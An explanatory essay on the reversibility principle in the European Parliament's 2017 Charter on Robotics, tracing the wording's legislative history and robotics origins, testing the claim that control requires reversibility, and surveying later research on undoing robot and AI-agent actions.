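# The reversibility principle in the European Parliament's Charter on Robotics

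## What does the Charter say about reversibility, and how was it received?

The Charter on Robotics is a voluntary code for people who design, study and use robots. The European Parliament annexed it to a resolution of 16 February 2017 on civil law rules for robotics, which dealt mainly with who should pay when a robot causes harm. One of the Charter's principles for engineers is headed "Reversibility". In three sentences, it deals with undoing what a robot has done, based on the claim that reversibility is "a necessary condition of controllability".

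The resolution began as a report by Mady Delvaux, a Luxembourg socialist. She was its rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the Parliament. The Committee on Legal Affairs had set up a working group on robotics in 2015, which delivered a first draft on 31 May 2016, according to Nathalie Nevejans's study for the committee, *European civil law rules in robotics*.

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose EU laws. Under Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal. The Commission can refuse but must give its reasons, as EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017) explained. Delvaux's report was such a request. The adopted text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked for a directive, a law that each member state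 writes into its own legislation. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, a register, an EU agency and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated machines.

The Charter comes at the end of the annex and has four parts: a code of conduct for robotics engineers, a code for research ethics committees (the panels that review studies on human participants), and two model licences, one for designers and one for users. Although they are called licences, each is a list of short statements addressed to "you", and the Charter names no authority that would issue them.

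### The three sentences

The Charter calls reversibility "a fundamental concept when programming robots to behave safely and reliably" because it is a necessary condition of controllability. On this view, a robot without reversibility is not controllable. A robot could still be hard to control for some other reason, even if it could reverse everything it does.

The drafters gave no argument for the claim and defined neither term, although "controllability" has a technical meaning. In control theory, the mathematics of steering systems, a system is controllable if suitable inputs can bring it from any state to any other. Paragraph 3 of the resolution uses "control" in a more ordinary sense, a person's ability to direct, stop or correct a machine, when it asks for a guarantee that "humans have control over intelligent machines at all times". The first sentence of the clause could have either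 meaning.

The second sentence describes the reversibility model, which "tells the robot which actions are reversible" and how to undo them. The model is stored knowledge, and it includes the states of the world in which each action can be undone. A kitchen robot that has put a cup on a shelf can take it down again, but it can't restore an egg it has cracked. The wording, which goes back to a 2007 robotics paper, allows for both cases, since the model is supposed to sort actions into those the robot can reverse and those it can't. But the clause gives engineers no guidance on whether the robot should refuse an irreversible action, warn somebody or wait for confirmation, even though a mistake in such an action is permanent.

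In the third sentence, the drafters turn from the robot to its users, who can "get back to the 'good' stage of their work" by undoing "the last action or a sequence of actions". Presumably the user decides which stage was good. The clause does not specify how many steps the robot may need to restore the earlier state. Undoing an action here resembles correcting a mistake in a word processor. This suits an operator assembling a part with a robotic arm, but it fits poorly when a delivery robot knocks over a passer-by, who is not its user and whose injury is not a mistake in anyone's work that can be undone.

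The reversibility clause imposes no duty. The code of conduct has eight headed principles after its preamble, and the other seven each give someone a duty: designers "should consider" people's safety, engineers "should remain accountable", research "should respect" fundamental rights. The verbs under "Reversibility" are all descriptive. Reversibility *is* a fundamental concept, a model *tells* the robot something, and an ability *allows* users to do something. Because the clause is in a code of conduct, the natural reading is that engineers ought to build such a model, but the clause doesn't state this.

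### The licence for designers

The duty appears later, in the twelfth of the thirteen items in the licence for designers. Under this item, an engineer "may not deploy a robot" without safeguarding the safety, efficacy and reversibility of the system's operation. This language is much stronger, as it is a prohibition with no exceptions.

The licence also differs from the clause in the code because it covers the operation of a whole system rather than single actions or sequences of actions. It's not obvious what reversing an operation would mean. It might mean that the robot can undo each thing it does, or only that the owner can withdraw the robot and go back to doing the work some other way, which is a far weaker demand.

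On the strict reading, the licence would forbid much that the Parliament plainly wanted. In the same resolution, the Parliament welcomes the growing use of robots in high-accuracy surgery, where incisions cannot be undone. Perhaps "safeguarding" requires an engineer only to protect whatever reversibility the task allows. That seems the more charitable interpretation, though nothing in the text settles it.

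The engineers' code refers to users' ability to undo undesired actions, but the licence for users does not entitle them to it. The licence lets users expect a robot to do any task it was explicitly designed for, and it forbids them to turn a robot into a weapon.

The Charter treats stopping a robot separately. The fourth item of the designers' licence asks for "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", provided that they are consistent with "reasonable design objectives". A kill switch prevents further effects but does not undo past ones. If a robot has dropped a glass, switching it off stops it from dropping another but does not repair the first. A kill switch can even prevent reversal, because a robot without power cannot carry out the steps that would put things right. Fitting one therefore satisfies the fourth item but not the twelfth. The drafters limited the kill switch to what is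 reasonable but put no such limit on reversibility, which is harder to build.

### From the draft to the vote

None of this wording changed in the Parliament. The European Parliament's draft of 31 May 2016 has the same three sentences under "Reversibility", the same prohibition in the licence for designers and the same line on kill switches.

Members edited the text around the reversibility provisions. Between draft and adoption, they added the words "self-determination" and "autonomy" to the passage on fundamental rights and to the first item of the designers' licence. They also added a phrase providing for the framework to be drawn up in consultation with a European research project on robotics and neuroscience. The changes outside the Charter were more substantial. A rule of strict liability, under which an injured person need not prove fault, became one of two options for the Commission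 to study.

Ten of the committee amendments, numbers 377 to 386, concern the Charter, and none would have changed the reversibility clause or the matching line in the licence. The committee amendments fill two volumes. The first, the European Parliament's *Amendment 1* (2016), covers amendments 1 to 132 and ends long before the annex, so any amendment to the clause would be in the second. Parltrack, an independent website that republishes the Parliament's records, lists the contents of both.

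Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal, signed seven of the ten amendments, and Parltrack's *Activities of Kaja Kallas related to 2015/2103(INL)* gives their wording. In the code of conduct, she wanted to replace the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle" and have risk assessments allow for "the requirement to take risks to innovate". She also wanted to make engineers accountable only for complying with their own professional codes, rather than for the effects of robotics on present and future generations. Her amendments on accountability and privacy are numbered 382 and 383. The code's "Safety" and "Reversibility" headings fall between those two, but she proposed no changes to either. Apparently she did not consider reversibility a burden on industry worth fighting, or did not notice that it might be one.

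The one gap in this record is Amendment 366, which Parltrack lists without any text just before the first amendments to the annex. It may have been a proposal to delete the whole annex, which would have removed the reversibility clause too but would hardly count as an objection to reversibility.

One member proposed in Amendment 354 that the Commission consider rules under which certain robots would stop working "in a safe manner, thereby enabling human control" whenever a producer or owner decided. The adopted list of options for the Commission does not include this proposal.

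The committee's version, *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017), came out on 27 January 2017. Its recitals don't mention the Charter's origin. The adopted resolution adds a recital stating that the Parliament drew up the Charter "with the assistance of the Scientific Foresight Unit", part of its in-house research service, and a citation of that unit's study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems, meaning machines in which software controls physical parts.

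The plenary vote itself has left two sets of figures in circulation:

| Source | For | Against | Abstentions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Reporter | 396 | 123 | 85 | 604 |
| Parltrack | 451 | 138 | 20 | 609 |

The first set of figures also appears in the European Parliament's press release (2017), Insurance Journal (2017) and Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income*. The second comes from *Civil law rules on robotics*, a summary in the Parliament's procedural database. Both sets are given for the resolution as a whole, so they cannot both be right.

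The most likely explanation, though only a guess, is that whoever wrote the database summary copied the total from the wrong vote. The Polish version of the official minutes, the European Parliament's *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017), lists 28 roll-call votes on Delvaux's report that day, including four on parts of a single passage in the annex and a final vote on the resolution. The two totals differ by only five, as one would expect from two votes in the same sitting. The figure of 396 votes is better attested, although the news reports may all have taken it from the press release, in which case their agreement adds little evidence. The resolution passed by a wide margin on either count.

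### What force the Charter has

The Charter is not binding, because it is an annex to a request that the Commission was free to refuse. The Parliament also describes the engineers' code, in its preamble, as "voluntary" and as a set of general principles and guidelines.

Engineers may choose whether to follow the code, but under the annex's introduction to the Charter, the Commission "should take into account the principles" in the Charter when it proposes legal acts on robotics. An idea from a voluntary code could therefore have become a legal requirement. The word "should" makes this only a recommendation, and the Commission answered it in a separate reply to the resolution.

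The licences are harder to classify. "May not deploy" is worded like a condition in a permit, but nobody grants the permit, and the Charter lists no penalty for deploying the robot anyway. Kallas's amendment 385 would have removed the doubt by stating that recommendations on licences "are not binding", but the adopted text does not include that sentence. The omission can't have given the licences any force, because the Parliament had no power to bind robot makers by resolution, but it left the prohibition without an accompanying explanation of its status.

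Some members preferred a non-binding instrument on principle. In the plenary debate on 15 February (European Parliament, 2017), Michał Boni, speaking for the civil liberties committee, argued that "this is not the time for strong regulation". He favoured principles in a code of conduct approved by all stakeholders, together with existing laws adjusted to the new problems.

### Reception

Press and politicians argued about issues other than reversibility. European Sources Online's *Initiative on civil law rules on robotics and artificial intelligence* collects headlines from 12 January 2017. The BBC's was about robots' legal status and whether they need a kill switch, which takes up one line in the designers' licence. EurActiv's was about "free cash" for people who lose their jobs to robots, and Politico's was about members who "fear the rise of the robots". None of these headlines mentioned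 undoing what a robot has done.

Delvaux's complaint after the vote was about employment. The plenary had dropped a recital on job losses and a possible tax on robots' work, and Insurance Journal quotes her disappointment that members "refused to take account of possible negative consequences on the job market". Agence Europe describes her as embittered by the amendments to her text. Neither report suggests that the amendments affected the Charter, and the plenary left its reversibility wording unchanged.

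The Parliament's own publicity did not mention reversibility either. The press release, as EU Reporter published it, describes the code of conduct as a way to keep robot design within legal and ethical standards and respectful of human dignity. The longer summary that Parltrack reproduces names the code's four general principles (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice) and mentions privacy and safety.

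Later commentary on the clause itself is hard to find in law or robotics. This may be partly because the clause imposed no duty and carried no sanction. Lawyers had electronic personhood and strict liability to argue over, both of which could have changed who pays for an accident. The lack of commentary is only weak evidence of agreement. Nobody in the committee moved to amend the claim that control requires reversibility, and the drafters never had to defend it.

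## Where does the principle come from, and how does a reversibility model work?

Most of the reversibility clause is several years older than the Charter. Its first two sentences appear in *Don't Do Things You Can't Undo*, a 2007 robotics conference paper by Kruusmaa, Gavshin and Eppendahl, the first in the introduction and the second at the start of the definitions. The closest match for the third sentence is in Gavshin's 2011 doctoral thesis, *Intrinsic Robot Safety through Reversibility of Actions*, where the passage is about computer software. The thesis uses the Estonian spelling of his name, Gavšin.

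The left-hand column has the wording that the European Parliament (2017) adopted:

| Charter | Earlier wording | Written by |
|---|---|---|
| "being a necessary condition of controllability, is a fundamental concept when programming robots" | "a necessary condition of controllability, is a fundamental concept when programming robots" | Kruusmaa and colleagues |
| "tells the robot which actions are reversible and how to reverse them" | "tells the robot which actions are reversible and how to reverse them" | Kruusmaa and colleagues |
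| "undo undesired actions and get back to the 'good' stage of their work" | "undo undesired actions and get back to the 'good' state of their work" | Gavšin |

All eighteen words of the second sentence are the same. In the first, the drafters added "being" and removed "We suggest that", which turned a suggestion by three roboticists into a statement of fact. In the third, they joined two of Gavšin's sentences and cut the intervening words about software for editing texts and pictures. They also changed "state" to "stage", perhaps by mistake, since in all of this research the robot tries to restore a state.

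Copying is the only plausible explanation for a match of this length, but the drafters credited nobody, so how the words reached the Parliament can only be inferred. In the explanatory statement to her report, Delvaux wrote that the working group had consulted experts "from very diverse backgrounds" and that the resolution includes their contributions, but she did not name them there. Gavšin reprinted the 2007 paper as an appendix to his thesis, so one volume contains all three sentences. Somebody may have copied from that volume, or one of the Estonian researchers may have sent the working group a text.

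Another possible route is the Scientific Foresight Unit's study of cyber-physical systems, which the resolution cites. According to *How will robots change our lives?* (van Woensel, Kurrer and Kritikos, 2016), the Legal Affairs Committee requested the study as evidence for Delvaux's working group, whose debates went into her draft. This summary lists the study's concerns as accountability, liability, data ownership, privacy and physical safety, and does not mention undoing a robot's actions. It announced the study on 30 June 2016, a month after the date of the draft that already had the three sentences. The unit could have passed material to the drafters before publication, so the dates don't rule this route out, but nothing in the summary supports it.

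The drafters also borrowed from the code of ethics of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Under "Safety", the heading just before "Reversibility", they used its wording that engineers must "disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". Gavšin quotes the same line in his thesis, but the IEEE's code is so widely available that this is poor evidence of what the drafters had read.

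### One rule in place of many

Robot designers usually write a separate routine to prevent each kind of accident, such as collisions or falls. Kruusmaa and colleagues proposed a single rule instead, that a robot should avoid actions it can't undo. They speculated that the most undesirable actions, such as those that damage the robot or its surroundings, are irreversible. For example, falling down stairs is bad because the robot can't climb back up, and pushing a door shut is bad because it can't open it again. A robot that followed the rule would avoid both, even if no programmer had thought of stairs or doors.

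The rule also doesn't refer to any particular sensor. A programmer can write the code without knowing where the sensors are or whether a high reading means near or far. The three found this "an odd sensation after years of reaching for a manual".

### States, actions and the way back

To follow the rule, a robot needs a way to determine which actions it can reverse. This would be simple in a perfectly predictable world, where a graph could show each state as a point and each action as an arrow from one state to another. An action from s to s′ is reversible if some arrow leads back from s′ to s. If the way back may take several actions, the task is to find loops in the graph, a standard problem in graph theory.

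Real robots have imprecise sensors and wheels that slip, so Kruusmaa and colleagues built their definitions from things a robot can measure. A state is a list of sensor readings, and an action is a list of motor commands, such as how far to turn each wheel. The same action in the same state can have different results, depending on the robot's surroundings.

A reversibility is a pair of state-action pairs, written ((s, a), (s′, ā)). It is a prediction that if action a takes the robot from s to s′, action ā will take it from s′ back to s. The reversibility model is the set of these predictions that the robot expects to hold. It can grow or shrink with experience, and a designer can supply part or all of it in advance.

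A reversibility holds weakly if ā *can* lead back to s, and strongly if ā *always* does. If a robot rolls down a ramp and its wheels slip on one in five attempts to climb back, the reversibility holds weakly but not strongly. When a can end in several states, the designer must also decide whether to require a way back from every one of them or from only one. Together, these two choices give four definitions. Kruusmaa and colleagues chose the stricter option both times, but they treated the robot's world as predictable in practice, so the choice made no real difference to their experiment.

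A physical machine never returns to exactly the same readings. The definition therefore includes a tolerance, ε. If the robot ends in state y, it counts as back when the distance d(y, s) is less than ε. To get the distance, the program adds up the differences between old and new readings, sensor by sensor:

d(y, s) = |y₁ − s₁| + |y₂ − s₂| + … + |yₙ − sₙ|

Someone has to choose ε, and that choice determines whether a chair ten centimetres from its original position counts as back in place.

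### An object two units out of place

In the paper's worked example, the robot starts with a model that covers only its wheels. Its state consists of two wheel counters, and it reverses any movement by repeating it with the sign changed, so it undoes a move of ten units forward by moving ten units back. This works as long as the robot can turn its wheels. The designers then add a front proximity sensor, which measures the distance to whatever is ahead, and the robot tries its old reversals again to see which still work.

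Suppose the sensor reads 15. The robot moves forward 10 units and the reading falls to 5. It then backs up 10 units and the reading returns to 15, so the reversibility holds.

If an object is 8 units ahead, the robot goes forward 10 units as before and pushes the object for the last 2. After it backs up 10 units, its wheel counters are at zero again, but the proximity sensor reads 10 instead of 8. The distance between the old and new states is 2, so with any tolerance of 2 or less the reversibility fails and the robot deletes it from the model. The robot has learned that this movement is bad without any concept of an object or of pushing. If the object were a fixed wall and the wheels skidded for the last 2 units, the robot would end up 2 units behind its starting point and get the same readings.

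Kruusmaa and colleagues point out that, instead of deleting the failed reversal, the robot could look for a longer way back. It could drive round the object, push it 2 units the other way and return to where it started. With a gripper, it could drag the object back. Pushing would then count as reversible. The model therefore describes what one particular robot can undo, and the same push may be reversible for one robot and irreversible for another.

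### The Khepera experiment

Kruusmaa and colleagues tested the idea on a Khepera II, a cylindrical robot about 7 cm across with a ring of eight proximity sensors. They ran it in a rectangular enclosure and in a smaller triangular one, only slightly larger than the robot, where collisions were more likely. In each enclosure the robot made one run with only forward and backward steps and another with turns as well.

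The robot repeated a cycle of three moves: an action, its supposed reversal, and a random action that took it somewhere new. After each reversal, the program recorded how far the readings were from their starting values. To predict the outcome of a new action, the program looked up the most similar situation in its memory and predicted a collision if the reversal had failed that time. If it found nothing similar enough, it guessed.

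For comparison, a reinforcement learning program, which learns from rewards and penalties, used the same movements. It received a reward that grew with the distance covered and a penalty of 5 for each collision. The experimenters detected collisions by watching for stalled motors, a signal that the reversibility program never used for learning.

With straight-line motion, both programs reached about 80% correct predictions within 200–300 steps. When the motion included turning, they levelled off only after about 1,900–2,100 steps. The reversibility program learned about as fast as the other program in the rectangle and slightly more slowly in the triangle, even though it could test a reversal only at every third step, while the other got feedback at every step.

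That is a good result for a program that nobody had taught about collisions. But the robot moved at random throughout, so the experiment measured how well the model predicted collisions, not how safely a robot would behave if it used the model to choose its movements. Eppendahl and Kruusmaa had tested this in 2006 with a robot that moved back and forth between two walls. Neither test involved people or breakable objects.

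Later work also qualified the claim that the method works with any sensors. Gavšin and Kruusmaa repeated the comparison in 2011 with two simulated robots of different sizes, in a paper reprinted in Gavšin's thesis. The reversibility program did about 5% worse than reinforcement learning on the larger robot and about 10% worse on the smaller. They had to set the tolerances by hand, and they conceded that the same code would not run interchangeably on different machines.

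The 2007 experiment also had a failure that bears on the Charter. In the triangular enclosure, the wheels occasionally got stuck on the uneven floor, and the rate of correct predictions fell sharply around steps 1,400–1,700 of the straight-line run and 3,700–4,100 of the run with turns. A robot that can't move always ends in the state it started from, so all its actions counted as perfectly reversible. The program therefore predicted no collisions, but the stalled motors registered as collisions. Kruusmaa and colleagues blame their scoring method more than the learning, and they are right that the model was accurate about reversibility, but a robot can be perfectly reversible by this measure and still be useless.

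### Reversibility as a backup

Gavšin, whose thesis Kruusmaa supervised at Tallinn University of Technology, accepted that the rule alone could not control a robot. A robot guided only by reversibility "would do nothing in most environments", he wrote, because doing nothing is usually the safest course. He also accepted that many useful actions are irreversible, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner cleaning the floor.

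His solution was to use reversibility only when none of the designer's rules covers an action. Before the robot acts, its control program submits the action to a safety module, which first looks for a rule that applies. A rule might forbid the robot to push anything, or permit an irreversible action that is the robot's whole purpose. If no rule applies, the module checks whether the robot can undo the action. If it can, the module permits the action and supplies the steps to undo it, which the robot carries out straight afterwards.

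A cleaning robot that needs to clean under a chair could push the chair away, drive round it and push it back. If the detour would take too long or use too much energy, the module treats the push as irreversible and forbids it.

A reversibility model needs a measure of how hard an action is to undo. Gavšin kept a version of the 2007 method, which relies on the robot's past experience, and added one that relies on simulation. The new method simulates sequences of actions that begin with action a and return to the original state s, and it adds up the predicted costs of their steps. The least costly sequence determines C(s, a), which is zero for a perfectly reversible action and minus infinity for one that cannot be undone. The robot may act if C(s, a) is at or above a threshold that the designer can set.

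Gavšin's formula is flawed because it multiplies the cost of each step by the probability of its outcome and counts only the outcomes in which the robot gets back. A return step that costs 10 contributes −10 if it always works but only −1 if it works one time in ten, so the less reliable step makes the action look more reversible. He can't have intended this, since elsewhere he asks for a path with "high probability of success", but a designer who copied the formula as written would get a module that favours unreliable ways back.

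He tested the module on a Scitos G5, a much larger robot, which had to cover an area of 5 by 4 metres containing one movable round object. He divided the area into 80 cells and compared three settings, with five runs of each in a real room and five in simulation:

| Setting | Cells covered | Where the object ended up | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All actions allowed | 80 | 1.5–1.9 m away on average | Fastest |
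| No action that moves the object | 76–79 | Almost unmoved | At least 50% slower |
| Reversible actions only | 80 | Very close to its first position | 3–10% slower |

With the reversible setting, the robot did the whole job and left the room nearly as it had been. In a related test, the program also classed pushing the object into a corner as irreversible, because the robot would have no room to get behind it. But the demonstration depended on a lot of preparation. The robot had only one object to recognise, Gavšin adjusted the simulation by hand, and a computer needed about four hours to work out possible routes for the real room. He says the quality of the robot's perception, planning and simulation limits the method's use elsewhere.

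### From avoiding to undoing

Under the 2007 rule, which applies before the robot acts, the robot shouldn't do anything it can't undo. The Charter takes over the definition of the reversibility model but leaves out this rule, which the model was meant to serve. After the definition, the Charter adds a sentence about users, who can undo an unwanted action after it has happened.

That sentence was only part of the survey of earlier work in Gavšin's thesis, where he describes the undo command in editing software and then mentions robots with laser or touch-screen controls that let a person undo the last action. The drafters did not use his own safety measure, the module that stops a robot from taking irreversible actions on its own initiative.

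The change also affects who decides whether an action has been undone. In the experiments, the program decided by comparing sensor readings. If a robot scratched a table while moving a cup and then put the cup back, the program would count the move as undone as long as no sensor could detect the scratch. Under the Charter, the user decides, and would presumably object to the scratch.

The difference matters most for an irreversible action such as cracking an egg. The Charter's undo cannot restore a broken egg. Under the 2007 rule, the robot would never crack one, which is safe but limits what it can cook. With Gavšin's module, a designer could let the robot crack eggs and still have it refuse irreversible actions that nobody had foreseen.

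## Is reversibility a necessary condition of control?

The reversibility clause contains a short argument. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs:

1. A safe and reliable robot must be controllable.
2. A robot is controllable only if its actions are reversible.
3. So engineers must build robots whose actions are reversible.

The conclusion follows if "controllable" means the same thing in both premises. Paragraph 3 of the resolution supports the demand for control, but not the claim that control requires reversibility. That claim comes from the 2007 paper, where Kruusmaa and colleagues assert it once, in passing, without an argument, and their experiment didn't test it.

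### Controllability in control theory

In control theory, reversibility is a necessary condition of control. *Classical controllability* (LaValle, 2020) defines a system as controllable if some series of inputs can take it from any state to any other. If an action takes a controllable robot from state s to state s′, some series of inputs must therefore take it back to s, so every action in a controllable system is reversible.

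It also follows that a single action that cannot be undone makes a system uncontrollable. LaValle's example is a number x whose rate of change can be anything from 0 to 1. The number can rise or stay the same, but no input can bring it from 1 down to 0. Similarly, a robot that can only add salt to a soup cannot make it less salty.

Undoing one action may take several others. A machine might have three states, A, B and C, and one button that moves it from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. The machine is controllable, since enough presses lead from any state to any other. But to undo the step from A to B, the user has to press the button twice more, passing through C. The program in the 2007 experiment tried only one reversing action for each move, so it would have classed all three steps as irreversible.

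Vehicles can work like this too. The Dubins car, a mathematical model of a car that only drives forwards, can get from any position to any other on an infinite plane, as LaValle notes, but not necessarily once there are obstacles. On open ground it can undo a metre of driving by looping back to where it started, but a narrow alley leaves it no room to turn.

Controllability guarantees that a way back exists, but it doesn't limit how long the return takes or what happens along the way. If the three-state machine runs a saw in state C, its user can't undo the step from A to B without starting the saw.

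The proof also depends on which definition of controllability one uses. NPTEL's *Controllability, Observability and Stability of Discrete Time Systems* lists three: inputs can bring any state to any other, any state to zero, or zero to any state. The three are equivalent in continuous time. In discrete time, where the system moves in steps, a system may be able to reach zero from every state but not to return. Purdue University gives an example in which every state goes to zero within two steps with no input. Such a system is controllable under the second definition even if its inputs are too weak to ever restore its earlier state.

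A robot with this weaker kind of controllability can, for example, always get to its charging dock but can't always return to what it was doing. This is arguably closer to what people want from a safe robot, and it doesn't require reversibility.

The converse of the claim fails under the standard definition. Dahleh, Dahleh and Verghese (2011), in *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control*, give a system with two numbers and one input u:

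x₁(k+1) = x₁(k) + u(k)

x₂(k+1) = x₂(k) + u(k)

In a system whose state is a pair of numbers, each input might add the same amount to both. An input of −u then cancels an input of u, so every action can be reversed in one step. But the difference between the numbers never changes, so the system can get from (0, 0) to (5, 5) but never to (5, 4). Similarly, a robot with one motor driving both wheels can retrace any movement but can't turn. The robot with stuck wheels in 2007 was an extreme case, because it was reversible but couldn't go anywhere.

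How much this matters for a real robot depends on what its state includes. If the state is only the angles of an arm's joints, a typical industrial arm is controllable, and even the movement that cracks an egg is reversible, because the arm can return to its earlier position. If the state also includes the egg, the arm is uncontrollable, and by the same reasoning so is every robot that cooks, cuts, glues or cleans. Control in the technical sense does require reversibility, but a safe robot doesn't have to be controllable in that sense, and the Parliament can't have meant that it does, since hardly any useful robot would qualify.

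### Human control and the surgeon's robot

Robot-assisted surgery is a counterexample if control is meant in the ordinary sense. The surgeon can close an incision, but it heals with a scar, so the patient doesn't return to the earlier state. Yet the surgeon directs the robot throughout and can stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems* says that such a device isn't strictly a robot, because it "cannot perform surgery without direct human control".

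The European Parliament applied a similar idea of control to surgery. Paragraph 33 of the resolution leaves the planning of treatment and the final decision to carry it out with a human surgeon. The paragraph doesn't mention reversibility.

The best reply is that control includes correcting mistakes as well as directing and stopping the robot. On this view, a surgeon who uses a robot to cut in the wrong place controlled the robot but has no control over the result. The reply has some force, because people often discover a mistake only after the robot has finished, when it is too late to direct or stop it.

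It doesn't justify the claim as it stands, though, because correcting a mistake seldom means restoring the earlier state. A surgeon who nicks a blood vessel clamps and stitches it, which leaves the patient in a new but acceptable state. Control can't require full restoration, since people control scalpels and bulldozers even though the effects can't be fully undone.

Control still requires something weaker than reversibility, which is that a person has a chance to intervene before a mistake becomes permanent. The person can intervene after a reversible action, but must have the chance to approve an irreversible one beforehand or stop it partway through. Reversibility is therefore one way of keeping control, and it matters most when a robot works unsupervised or too fast for anyone to check each step.

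### How certain the way back has to be

An undo that usually fails gives a user little control. Kruusmaa and colleagues had distinguished weak from strong reversibility for a single reversing action. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction in automated planning, where a program works out in advance which actions lead to a goal. Here, undoing an action can take many steps, each with several possible outcomes. An action is weakly reversible if there is a chance of undoing all its effects, and strongly reversible if some policy (a rule for choosing the next action in each state) will always undo them eventually.

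One example is airing a room by opening a window and a door. Closing the door sometimes fails, and closing the window may break the window, which no action in the example can repair. Airing the room is therefore only weakly reversible.

Med and colleagues then add a safe way of closing the window that works only when the door is shut and there is no draught. The robot can keep trying to shut the door until it succeeds, and then close the window. If the door was shut to begin with, airing the room is now strongly reversible. An engineer can thus make an action reversible by adding a better way to undo it, without changing the action itself.

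The Charter's "ability to undo" could mean either kind of reversibility. Users can rely only on strong reversibility, and even that sets no limit on how long undoing an action can take, since the door might need a hundred attempts.

This method needs a complete list of actions and their possible outcomes, which nobody has for a home or a street. Researchers in reinforcement learning have tried to estimate reversibility from experience instead. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, defined the degree of reversibility of action a in state s as the highest probability of ever getting back to s, whatever policy the agent follows:

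φ(s, a) = sup_π P_π(return to s | action a in state s)

An action with φ = 1 is reversible and one with φ = 0 is irreversible. Since φ is hard to calculate, they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. If a vase is always whole before it is broken, the network learns to assign that order a high probability, and the program treats the change as irreversible. They proved that the resulting score is at least half the probability of return under the agent's current policy, so a score near zero means a return is unlikely. One of their programs rejects any action whose score is too low and picks another.

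The network can wrongly classify a move as irreversible because the agent never reverses it. For example, an agent that always visits the kitchen before the hall may learn that there is no way back to the kitchen. Grinsztajn and colleagues acknowledge this risk and reduce it by using agents whose behaviour varies. They also point out that irreversibility can be good when it removes a risk permanently. For example, a bomb-disposal robot that destroys a shell has done its job because nobody can restore the shell.

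Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combined an estimate of this kind with a way to undo actions. Their program records how often the agent gets back to a state within a fixed number of steps, and penalises actions after which it rarely does. When an action turns out much worse than expected, the program returns the agent to its previous state. In CliffWalking, a simulated grid with a cliff along one edge, this reduced falls by more than 99.8%. In a simulated taxi task, it reduced illegal actions by at least 99.9%.

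Sorstkins and colleagues found that the rollback was the critical component, but in a simulation the program can move the agent back from the cliff by changing a variable. That would not bring back a physical robot from the bottom of a cliff. The results show how valuable an undo is when it takes no effort, but not how an engineer could build one for a physical robot.

### What an undo can miss

Factory assembly best fits the Charter's picture of users getting back to a good stage of their work. In *Towards Error Handling in a DSL for Robot Assembly Tasks*, Laursen, Buch and colleagues (2014) proposed that a robot recover from an error by running part of its program backwards and trying again. They hoped this would eliminate many errors, because small variations in position would make the next attempt different.

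They had not yet built this, but they had identified steps it couldn't reverse. A part may have bent, two parts may have clicked together, or the robot may be unable to put a part back in the feeder it came from. The right reversal can also depend on context. Switching a port off normally reverses switching it on, but not if the port powers a gripper that the robot needs to reverse the next step.

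The most detailed tests of failed undo come from software. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, studied the tools that AI agents use to edit files, change databases and send messages. They set three requirements for exact restoration. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. They then sorted 536 tools from 20 servers into five classes:

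| Class | Possible recovery | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | None needed | Act | 333 |
| R1, restorable | The exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | An accepted equivalent, at a limited and knowable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 |
| R3, hard to recover | Only through a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
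| R4, irreversible | None | Never act without authorisation | 115 |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are classed as irreversible and only 31 as restorable. Even those 31 are doubtful. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed, and moved 30 of the 31 to worse classes. A review by one co-author isn't an independent check, but it suggests how much the ratings depend on what the reviewer counts, such as whether an outsider might have seen the change.

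Waghmare and Sufi also tested particular undo methods on test files and databases. In one test, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the test program undid the agent's edit by restoring a saved copy. This erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the test. A more careful method merged the file versions, removing the agent's edit and keeping the second writer's. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

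In a database test, undoing an agent's action by deleting the table it had created also deleted a row that someone else had added later. The database then looked the same as it had before the agent acted. By the measure in the 2007 paper, the distance between the old and new states would be zero, so the undo would count as a complete success. The Charter has the same problem, because its undo returns users to the good stage of their own work and does not account for other people's work.

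Whether an action is reversible can also depend on details that the user never sees. Reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. None of the three restored text from a more elaborate editor. In Git, a system for tracking versions of code, the documented undo restored the files but lost the record of an unfinished merge. Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test specific claims, so the results don't show how often undo fails in everyday use.

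An agent can delete a message it has sent, but anyone who has read it still knows what it said. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate disclosure to outsiders as irreversible, even when backups exist. Similarly, a domestic robot that sends video of a bedroom to the wrong person cannot undo the disclosure once that person has watched it.

Undoing an action is sometimes possible but unwise. If a robot has painted a wall slightly the wrong shade, stripping the paint may cost more than the mistake. Undoing an action can also be dangerous, because the surroundings have changed in the meantime. A robot arm that retraces its path may hit a worker who has stepped into the space it left. A robot that has carried someone out of a burning room should not carry them back in. An undo needs its own safety check because it is a new action.

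After many accidents, once the robot has stopped, the useful responses are repair and compensation. If a delivery robot breaks a passer-by's wrist, a doctor can repair it, perhaps imperfectly, and money can compensate her for the pain and lost wages. The Parliament clearly expected harm of this kind, since it proposed a fund to pay for damage that no insurance covers.

Waghmare and Sufi's compensable class covers both repair and compensation, but the party the agent acts for decides whether the substitute is acceptable. That works for a user's own files, but if the agent breaks someone else's wrist, the injured person should decide.

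### Robots whose work is irreversible

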